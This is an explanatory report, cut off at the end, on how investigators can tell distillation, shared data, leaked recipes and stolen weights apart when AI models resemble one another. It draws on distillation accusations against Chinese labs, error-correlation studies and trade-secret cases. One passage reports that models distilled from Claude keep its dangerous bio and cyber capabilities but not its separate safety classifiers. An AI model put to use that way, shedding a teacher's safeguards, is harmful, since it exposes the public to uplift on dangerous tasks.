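Moonshot denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation. Even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm at the time that Moonshot had used distillation, according to the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

The weakest of the accusations dates from October 2026, when The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. The claim may well be true, given the two companies' alleged record, but it currently rests on anonymous sources. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot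 AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published logs, account records or training data to support it.

### How much of the progress distillation explains

The three American agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement". The scale is good evidence that the companies wanted the data, but a company can spend heavily on something that helps only a little, particularly when it is short of chips and has few other ways to spend the money.

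Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks (those in which a model acts over many steps) with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This is plausible, but Anthropic does not say how many exchanges it used, which student model it trained or how far the scores rose. A useful experiment would train several copies of one base model on different numbers of Claude's answers and plot their scores against the number of answers. It would also train copies on the same numbers of answers from a freely available teacher model. Without this second group, the experiment could not separate what Claude's answers add, which is the point in dispute, from the value of good training data in general.

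Lambert is the best-informed of the sceptics, although as a builder of open models he has a stake in the question. When Anthropic published its February figures, he judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that the other two companies had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, Olmo 3's dataset for supervised fine-tuning had about 20 billion tokens. He still would not call distillation a "crucial factor" in the Chinese companies' post-training.

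The part of this argument that relied on small numbers is weaker now. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July were about 80 times its February count. Under Lambert's assumption about length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, which is not small even compared with a pre-training dataset. The real figure could be far lower, because a coding agent may send dozens of requests for a single task, and many of those requests repeat the same text.

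He also argues that imitating a teacher is an early stage of post-training, which he says normally takes on the order of a million prompts. The long process that follows, of generating more data, filtering it and running reinforcement learning, now contributes much more of the final performance than it used to. If he is right, the benefit of extra transcripts levels off well before 151 million, and distillation matters less with each generation of models. He expects distillation to help most when a company enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead, and where a first batch of a stronger model's answers could get a student model started.

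Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers have seen student models get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, and the teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open set of reasoning data, have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax seems to have expected the new model to be a better teacher than the old one, but it may not have been.

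Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The American agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks that, given the timing, Fable probably had no effect on K3. In its account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic says that the vast majority of the relayed requests went to Opus, another Claude model, and does not mention Fable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, believes that Moonshot distilled Claude, probably mostly Fable, but calls this "nothing close to the whole story". He notes that K3's preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index lies exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If that score holds up, K3's jump was smaller than Moonshot's comparison with Fable suggested, which leaves less to explain by distillation or theft. Distillation could still have helped, because the trend itself has included distilled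 models since late 2024, if the agencies are right about when distillation began.

The main question is how the companies would have fared without answers from American models. ByteDance is the closest there is to a test. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. This suggests that distillation saves time, but that a Chinese company can compete without it. However, ByteDance is much richer than Moonshot and has a huge supply of its own video data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* takes this difference into account and predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, felt most by the independent companies.

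Better defences against distillation don't provide a clear test of how much the Chinese companies depend on it. Anthropic says its new safeguards cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. If distillation were the core of the companies' work, their progress should have slowed noticeably afterwards. But the same reports that accuse DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Astra say that they turned to OpenAI because Anthropic's models had become harder to use, so they may have just switched to another source of data. Distillation can explain why a company catches up sooner than expected in the skills it targeted, but the published evidence isn't enough to estimate how much sooner.

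### What the student takes from the teacher

Training raises the probability of the teacher's tokens, so the student picks up whatever those tokens have in common, including frequent phrases, the layout of answers and the order in which the teacher tackles a problem. It can also pick up the teacher's name. Lambert says that training on next tokens makes clusters of them reappear regularly in the student's output, and that this is why the output of some Chinese models identifies them as Claude. He thinks this probably comes from training on reasoning traces in particular. A developer could prevent it by deleting every mention of Claude from the data, so a model without this output could still have been distilled from Claude.

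A student model also learns its teacher's mistakes, because it is trained to reproduce the teacher's text whether or not that text is true. Filtering removes some of them, but a filter that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem will keep a trace that reached the right answer through a faulty step. Errors that cannot be checked automatically, such as invented historical details, are more likely to survive. A student can therefore share unusual errors with its teacher without having any of the teacher's weights.

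Anthropic says its researchers found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over. It says Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Some of them are separate classifiers that block requests before or after the model handles them, and a student trained on successful answers has no copy of these. The student would learn to refuse dangerous requests only if its maker left refusals in the data or trained it to refuse by other means.

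The student does not receive the teacher's weights, even if it learns to give the same answers. For example, suppose a toy teacher model multiplies its input first by 2 and then by 6, so that an input of 5 produces 60. The student is trained only on the teacher's inputs and outputs, and learns to multiply by 3 and then by 4. It now gives the same answer as the teacher for every input, but neither of its two weights matches the teacher's. Further training would not bring them closer, because there is no error left to correct. A language model has billions or trillions of weights, and there is no reason to expect a student that started from its own initialisation to arrive at the same ones.

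## How do models trained separately come to resemble each other?

A student model resembles its teacher because its maker trained it on answers collected from the teacher. But two models can share phrases, mistakes and a name even if neither company has sent requests to the other's model.

### Chatbot text on the public web

People post chatbot answers on forums, blogs and question-and-answer sites, and the programs that gather pre-training data collect these pages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, acknowledges in an appendix that some web pages in the training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that R1's base model may have learned from them indirectly.

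DeepSeek denies adding such text on purpose. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it pre-trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. DeepSeek also told the journal Nature's referees that R1's post-training had not involved copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this denial as convincing as a published one could be. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but he thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough to work without OpenAI's examples. That makes DeepSeek's account plausible, but a company can distil a model even when it doesn't need to, and DeepSeek has not published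 its training data.

An answer posted on a forum gives a model the same tokens to learn from as the same answer bought through the API. But a distiller chooses the prompts and can collect a hundred thousand answers about one skill, while the web supplies whatever people happened to post. Web text can therefore easily explain shared stock phrases, but it is harder to use it to explain a shared way of handling one narrow kind of coding task. It is still a possible explanation, because DeepSeek says the mathematics and code in its pre-training data already contained a great deal of step-by-step reasoning.

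Web text can also explain why a model gives another model's name as its own. A base model has no built-in record of who made it. After the words "I am a language model trained by", it gives the highest probability to the name that most often followed such words in its data, which for several years was probably OpenAI. Developers have to correct this in post-training with examples of the right name. If they include few examples, or write them only in English and Chinese, the model may still give the old name when asked in Portuguese. The answer also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that the provider places before the customer's message. These can include a name for the model, so the same weights may give different names through different services.

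A model that gives an unexpected name is occasionally right. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) checked 96 services that sell access to open-weight models through the marketplace OpenRouter. One claimed to offer Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but the model called itself Google's Gemma 4. The bills supported the model's answer, because different models split text into different numbers of tokens, and the service charged for Gemma 4's number on every message. The name alone could have been left over from training data.

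### Shared suppliers, ancestors and aims

Developers can train on chatbot conversations without crawling the web for them, because researchers publish collections. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took the test questions for *Artificial Hivemind* from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models that yielded over 37,000 suitable GPT-4 queries. Some developers also buy data. DeepSeek says it licenses proprietary datasets from outside providers, according to Stanford CRFM. A vendor can sell the same worked solutions to several developers, and may have used a chatbot to write them. The customers' models could then share odd habits, but no customer would find another's requests in its API logs.

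Models resemble each other even more closely when they share an open-weight base model. If two companies each fine-tune the same Qwen model, their products will have nearly the same weights, although neither company took anything from the other. An investigator who compares only the two products might conclude that one company copied the other. Comparing both products with published base models first would reveal their shared origin.

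Cisco has written a standard, the Model Provenance Constitution, for deciding when one model counts as derived from another. It excludes resemblances that come only from a shared architecture, tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), training dataset or training objective. Its example is Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, which have the same architecture and tokeniser but were trained separately. In doubtful cases, Cisco treats the models as independent, because a false accusation does immediate harm and later checks may still catch a missed link. However, the standard counts distillation as descent, so a "provenance link" in Cisco's sense doesn't show that anyone copied a weight file.

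Models that share a tokeniser can make the same mistakes. A model receives a word as one or more tokens rather than as letters, so two models that split a word the same way may both miscount its letters.

Companies also train their models towards similar goals, rewarding answers that are correct, polite and easy to read. For example, DeepSeek thought users would find reasoning in the first person more natural, but R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, tended to use "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek therefore had people rewrite some reasoning traces in a conversational style, then used a language model to produce more like them. As a result, R1 uses "I" more often. Another company with the same view of its customers could independently end up with the same style. Published methods also lead companies to train their models in similar ways, and Sun told Nature that almost all work on reinforcement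 learning for language models in 2025 might have been inspired by R1 in some way.

### How often models make the same mistake

The largest measurements of resemblance use multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Good models agree on most questions because both are right, so they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option. On Hugging Face, pairs did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if models picked wrong options at random. On Helm the average was 60%, compared with 33%.

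Random picking gives too low a baseline, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of errors, two unconnected models will agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the questions they both get wrong. This alone could account for much of the agreement on Helm. It is still a form of convergence, since the models tend to pick the same wrong options, but it requires no copying.

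Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes a pair of models agree more on errors. On Helm, coming from the same company added about two percentage points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. On Hugging Face, sharing a company and sharing an architecture each added about seven points, and the same increase in accuracy added five. The architecture figure probably includes some shared ancestry, because developers often build models with the same architecture from the same published weights.

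Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that also uses the probabilities the models give to each option:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach:

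chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × (average of 1 ÷ number of wrong options)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. With five options per question and an average of 0.8 for both models, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.79, the similarity is 0.14 ÷ 0.35 = 0.4. The similarity is zero when the models agree no more than independent models would, and one when they agree completely.

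The team sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The effect was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, so post-training may contribute to it. A preliminary check suggested that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture, may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse.

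Excluding pairs from the same developer removes many pairs that share weights, but some remain because companies build on each other's open models. Companies also distil those models, so independent convergence can't explain the whole trend. This matters less to an investigator, who needs to know how similar models on the market usually are, whatever the reason.

On some questions, nearly every model picks the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions on the benchmark MMLU-Pro that all 37 tested models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had picked among them at random, the most popular option should have drawn about 23% of the models. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did. The answer key may be wrong on a few of these questions, in which case the models were right. In *Do Large Language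 Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Such agreement makes combining models less useful. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, even though for 98% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer.

### Similar answers to open questions

Models also resemble one another on questions with no single right answer. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 such prompts to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per prompt from each. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between pairs of embeddings on a scale where identical answers score 1. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate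 your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. The researchers suggest shared data or training on other models' text as possible causes, but they could not tell which because the companies keep their training details private.

Jiang and colleagues found scores of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, far below the average of 0.81, but they warn that these pairs, which mostly answer different prompts, are not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a tougher comparison, using answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. This baseline accounts for most of the apparent gap, but ordinary pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 two to three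 times as often, so some convergence remains.

The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models. It is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be repeating what people write. Researchers would need answers from people to find out. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid online participants but dropped it because they suspected that chatbots had written most of the answers. Groups of writers that chatbots haven't influenced are becoming difficult to find.

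Even when models give similar answers, the answers carry some trace of the model that wrote them. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to each prompt from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that these 50 would have come from about 22 models if the model made no difference. The prompt also affects how similar the answers are. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. An investigator who uses only bland prompts will therefore find more resemblance between any two models.

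### Similar representations

At every layer, a model turns each input into lists of numbers called representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models grow, their representations become more alike, even when one model is trained on text and another on images. If this is right, two large models trained separately could have similar representations as well as similar answers.

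*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two flaws in the evidence that separately trained models converge. Some similarity scores rise with the number of values in each representation, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Two 40-layer models allow 1,600 comparisons and two 80-layer models allow 6,400, so deeper models tend to get a higher best score by chance.

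To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that the representations being compared no longer came from the same input, recalculated the score many times and used the results as a baseline. Most of the convergence in the models' overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close to each other remained. They measured this agreement by counting how many of each input's k nearest neighbours were the same in both models. For n inputs, unrelated representations should share a fraction of k ÷ (n − 1) of their neighbours, which is about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs. Real models share significantly more.

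*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this conclusion. It argues that the correction for picking the best-matching layers can itself remove the growth in overall similarity, so it is still unclear whether overall structure converges. The agreement about neighbours is more secure. It also appears between text models and image models, which nobody would suspect of being copies, so similar representations are poor evidence of copied weights.

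### Why a shared mistake can point to copying

People have long used shared mistakes to detect copying. In *Feist v. Rural* (US Supreme Court, 1991), a telephone company had planted fictitious entries in its directory, and four of them appeared in a competitor's. The competitor could have collected the genuine numbers itself, but it could only have got the fictitious ones by copying. The competitor still won, because the court held that the listings were not original enough for copyright, so copying them was not infringement.

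Scholars who trace how old manuscripts descend from one another use the same reasoning. Two careful scribes will agree wherever they copied correctly, so their agreement is little evidence of how their manuscripts are related. If two manuscripts omit the same line, one may descend from the other, or both may descend from a lost copy that lacked it. Scholars give less weight to errors that many scribes make independently, such as skipping from one occurrence of a word to the next.

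A shared answer is stronger evidence of copying when fewer unrelated models give it. Suppose a fraction q of unrelated models give the same answer as the company's model. An exact copy would give that answer with a probability of about one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 ÷ q. The ratio is about 1.1 for a correct answer that 90% of unrelated models give, and about 30 for a wrong answer that only one in 30 gives.

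Both of the manuscript scholars' exceptions apply to language models. A false claim on a popular website is like the line missing from the lost copy, since every model trained on that page may repeat it. A tempting wrong option is like the common slip. If 60% of unrelated models give the same wrong answer, the ratio falls to 1.7. If 87% of the models that miss a question choose the same wrong option, the ratio for two models that both chose it is only about 1.15. A rare correct answer, such as an unusual but valid proof, can be better evidence than a common mistake.

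The ratio of 30 compares copying with no connection between the models. The ratio would be much lower if copying were compared with distillation, because a student model can also learn its teacher's rare mistakes. Further mistakes from the same dataset would add little to the ratio.

### Similar compared with which models?

All these calculations depend on how unrelated models behave, so an investigator should run the same test on a reference group of other models before treating a resemblance as suspicious. These should be models released at about the same time as the two being compared, because newer models have probably seen more chatbot text and more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Compared with models from 2024, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable would probably look unusually alike, but so might any two leading models from the summer of 2026. Every model should also get the same prompts,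 system prompts and settings.

Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models and Qwen's API models were more similar than most to other models, even those from other companies. To correct for this, one can estimate the expected similarity of two models by adding each model's average similarity to the group, then subtracting the average for all pairs. For example, with made-up averages of 0.79 and 0.78 for the two models and 0.76 for all pairs, the expected similarity is 0.81. A measured similarity well above that, such as 0.95, would need some other explanation.

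Choosing the reference group is hard because some of its models may have a hidden connection to the company's model. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude. If the group consists of their models, Kimi may look normal because the others learned from Claude too. Kimi may stand out from a group that excludes them, but because of distillation rather than theft. Both comparisons are useful, since the group should match the explanation being tested. Comparison with models that have no known connection shows whether there is an unusual resemblance to explain, and comparison with models that developers openly distilled from the same teacher shows whether distillation could explain it.

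The size of the group limits how strong the evidence can be. A suspect model that is unrelated to the company's model, and otherwise comparable with a group of 19 unrelated models, still has a one in 20 chance of being the most similar to it. Lowering that chance to one in 1,000 would take 999 unrelated models, and far fewer companies release leading models in any one season. Ranking alone can't provide the very strong evidence needed to establish theft. The suspect and the company's model would have to be much more similar than the other pairs, or share traits that almost no other model has.

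Kim and colleagues did find a pair that stood out. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and chose the same wrong option in 99.87% of those cases. That is roughly four disagreements in 3,100 questions. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which was built on a close relative of the other, agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between Google's model and Writer's. The answers can't show whether the two share weights, one service passed requests to the other, or somebody mixed up the leaderboard's records.

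A later Writer model, Palmyra X5, also closely resembles another company's model, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Parikh asked 94 models for one-word answers to everyday questions and found that these two were each other's closest match. According to Parikh, an earlier study by Bruckner had found that the two models differed no more than two batches of answers from a single model typically do. Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base model for it. Parikh stresses that being each other's closest match does not prove that one model came from the other, and notes that hidden instructions may affect Palmyra's answers. Even if Palmyra X5 is built on Qwen3, Writer would not have needed to steal anything, because Alibaba offers Qwen3's weights for download.

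## What can hired staff and leaked methods carry to a rival?

A company can end up with a model similar to another's by building on the same published weights, as Writer may have done with Qwen3. It can also learn how a rival trained its model and then train its own. That knowledge may come from a paper, a new employee, a stolen document or a hacked supplier. It can produce a sudden gain because a better training method can improve a model as much as extra chips would.

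### How much computing a recipe can replace

A recipe answers practical questions, such as how large to make the model for a given amount of data, which web pages to throw out, and how to reward the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A record of failed experiments is valuable too, because it spares a rival from repeating them. Epoch AI expresses the value of better methods and data as effective compute:

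effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A company that adopts a method with an efficiency gain of three gets results that would otherwise have taken three times as much computation.

To estimate how much such gains matter, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this formula to the models' scores on the benchmark MMLU-Pro:

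ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

A recipe worth ten times as much computing adds 0.79 to the right-hand side, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%.

Developers differed widely in how efficiently they used computing. Microsoft's models matched models that small developers had trained with about 60 times as much computing, while DeepSeek's advantage over the same small developers was only 2.3 times. Mertens and colleagues call this advantage "secret sauce", but they include good datasets and teacher models in it, so some of it may come from distillation. Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer, with those at the 90th percentile using computing 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. One unusually efficient model is therefore poor evidence that its maker obtained somebody else's recipe.

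Among the best models, computing power accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. A leaked recipe should therefore be more useful to a rival for building a cheap, good model than for matching a leader that has far more chips. But the study may understate the value of today's recipes. It calculates computing power from model size and the amount of training text, which leaves out reinforcement learning, and its data end soon after the first reasoning models appeared.

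### What a head start is worth

A leaked recipe helps a rival only to the extent that it lets the rival do things it could not already do. If the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, a recipe m months ahead of the rival's own methods reduces the computing the rival needs by a factor of roughly g^(m/12). With a tenfold yearly fall, a six-month lead reduces it by a factor of about 3.2.

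Nobody knows g well. Ho and colleagues estimated it by assuming that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here b represents the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, where each generation was trained with a single recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives a factor of four, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20.

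Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) holds data and model size fixed and finds a factor of only 1.6 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a factor of two to six. Epoch AI's higher figure includes gains from better data, which Epoch thinks may account for most of the progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that existing estimates still differ by an order of magnitude.

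| Source | Yearly fall in computing needed | Stated uncertainty | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | | 1.3 times |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | | 1.4 to 2.4 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 2.4 times |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 3.2 times |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16 times (median) to 60 (weighted average) | 2 to 200 for the coming year | 4 to 7.7 times |

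These are averages over many methods, and a single unpublished method could be worth more than six months of average progress. Its value can also depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes an experiment from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) in which the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A rival with few chips would gain less from such a method than the company that invented it.

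### Published methods and the news that something works

Researchers at Google and its sister company DeepMind published the methods behind the biggest known gains, so rivals didn't need a leak to learn them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to Transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. Open releases save rivals still more work. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, the blogger aiproem relays a second-hand explanation that Chinese companies keep up because DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the others close the remaining gap through post-training.

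Even without the recipe, a rival benefits from knowing that an approach works. Suppose researchers have ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. Finding it by testing them one by one takes five and a half months on average. If a competitor announces which idea works, they need only one month.

OpenAI gave rivals this kind of help when it released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering. It hid the full reasoning traces and did not publish the details of its method. DeepSeek offered a preview of its own reasoning model in November and released R1 in January 2025. That gap of two to four months is about what we would expect if DeepSeek was already working on the problem and was encouraged by the announcement. It is also compatible with distillation, a former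 employee sharing the method or a stolen document, so the timing alone does little to distinguish between these explanations.

Many companies also improved at the same time. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models spread so quickly. Every later record-setting model in their data was a reasoning model. An investigator should therefore compare a rival's gain with other companies' gains after the same idea became known. An apparent acceleration may also not be real. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average.

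### Researchers who change employer

New employees bring judgment as well as facts. Tadepalli points out that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Much of such a researcher's value lies in judging which experiment to try next, a skill that is hard to write down or steal. A rival can usually hire for that skill lawfully, because American law typically treats an engineer's general skill and experience as the engineer's own. California, where many AI companies are based, also does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

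Elon Musk's company xAI tried to show that OpenAI had done more than hire its staff. xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, xAI claimed that eight employees who left for OpenAI had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026, writing that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," but let xAI try again.

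xAI amended its complaint and lost again on 15 June. Judge Lin found no showing that OpenAI had induced Li to take secrets, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. This time she dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* says that xAI "failed to prove" its claim, but the case ended before xAI had to prove anything. The question at that stage was whether its allegations, if true, would make OpenAI liable. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* is more precise: xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. The ruling does not establish that no secrets reached OpenAI.

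### Documents taken by an insider

The press often mentions the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, alongside distillation. There was strong evidence that Ding took confidential files, but very little that they were used. He began uploading them to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, they covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Such files could help a company build the machines it trains models on, but they contain neither a model's weights nor the full recipe for one.

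Ding also founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a company document he circulated in 2023 mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". His lawyers argued that nobody had shown any commercial use of the material and that many Google employees and contractors could open the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury still convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Prosecutors had a record of the files leaving Google's network, so they did not need to show that a rival product resembled Google's.

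In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. In October, the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

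### A breach at a supplier

AI companies pay outside experts to write training examples and talk to models. Mercor recruits these experts for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it knows something about what each is training its models to do.

In spring 2026, Mercor disclosed that hackers had breached it through malicious code in LiteLLM, a tool that many developers use to connect software to AI models. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and posted samples, including internal messages and videos of contractors working with the company's AI systems. Mercor did not confirm the size or authenticity of the leak, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Four terabytes could hold the weights of a leading model, but Mercor, a data supplier, has no obvious reason to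 have its customers' weights, and the videos could account for much of the size.

The data stolen from Mercor could be cheap for a rival, since the alleged asking price was $1 million and Mercor pays its contractors over $1.5 million a day, according to Kannegieter in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. He also stresses that it is unclear how much training data or information about AI companies' methods the leak contained. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* suggests that the main fear was that other companies would learn how Meta trains its models. By July, Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. None of these accounts names a model that anyone trained on the stolen data, so the case shows only a possible route to a rival.

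If a rival used the stolen data, its models could share some skills and mistakes with the models of Mercor's customers, just as if it had bought the data from Mercor. The rival might also get similar data lawfully. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants more clients in Asia, including Chinese model developers.

### Why a leaked recipe can look like copied weights

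A rival that follows a leaked recipe may choose the same unusual architecture, train on a similar mixture of data and reward the same style of answer. Its model could then improve quickly and share unusual behaviors with the original, much as a stolen copy would.

But the rival still has to train the model. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ takes 58 days on 50,000 chips and more than nine months on 10,000. A recipe 3.2 times as efficient would cut the run on 10,000 chips to about three months, before counting the time to collect data and fix mistakes. A rival that stole the weights would avoid this wait, which is longest for companies with few chips. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as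 MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A six-month lead in methods would not close a gap that large on any central estimate in the table.

Separate initialisations also mean that if two companies follow the same recipe, their weight files, W₁ and W₂, are statistically independent once the recipe is taken as given:

P(W₁, W₂ | recipe) = P(W₁ | recipe) × P(W₂ | recipe)

When two models are trained separately from the same recipe, someone who already knows the recipe learns nothing more about one model's weights by looking at the other's. Two people can likewise follow the same instructions for shuffling a deck of cards and end up with unrelated orders. An investigator who has both weight files can therefore compare them to distinguish a leaked recipe from a copied file. One exception is a leak of the training code together with its random seed, the number from which a computer generates the starting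 weights. A rival that left the seed unchanged could start from exactly the same weights.

### What a trade secret claim requires

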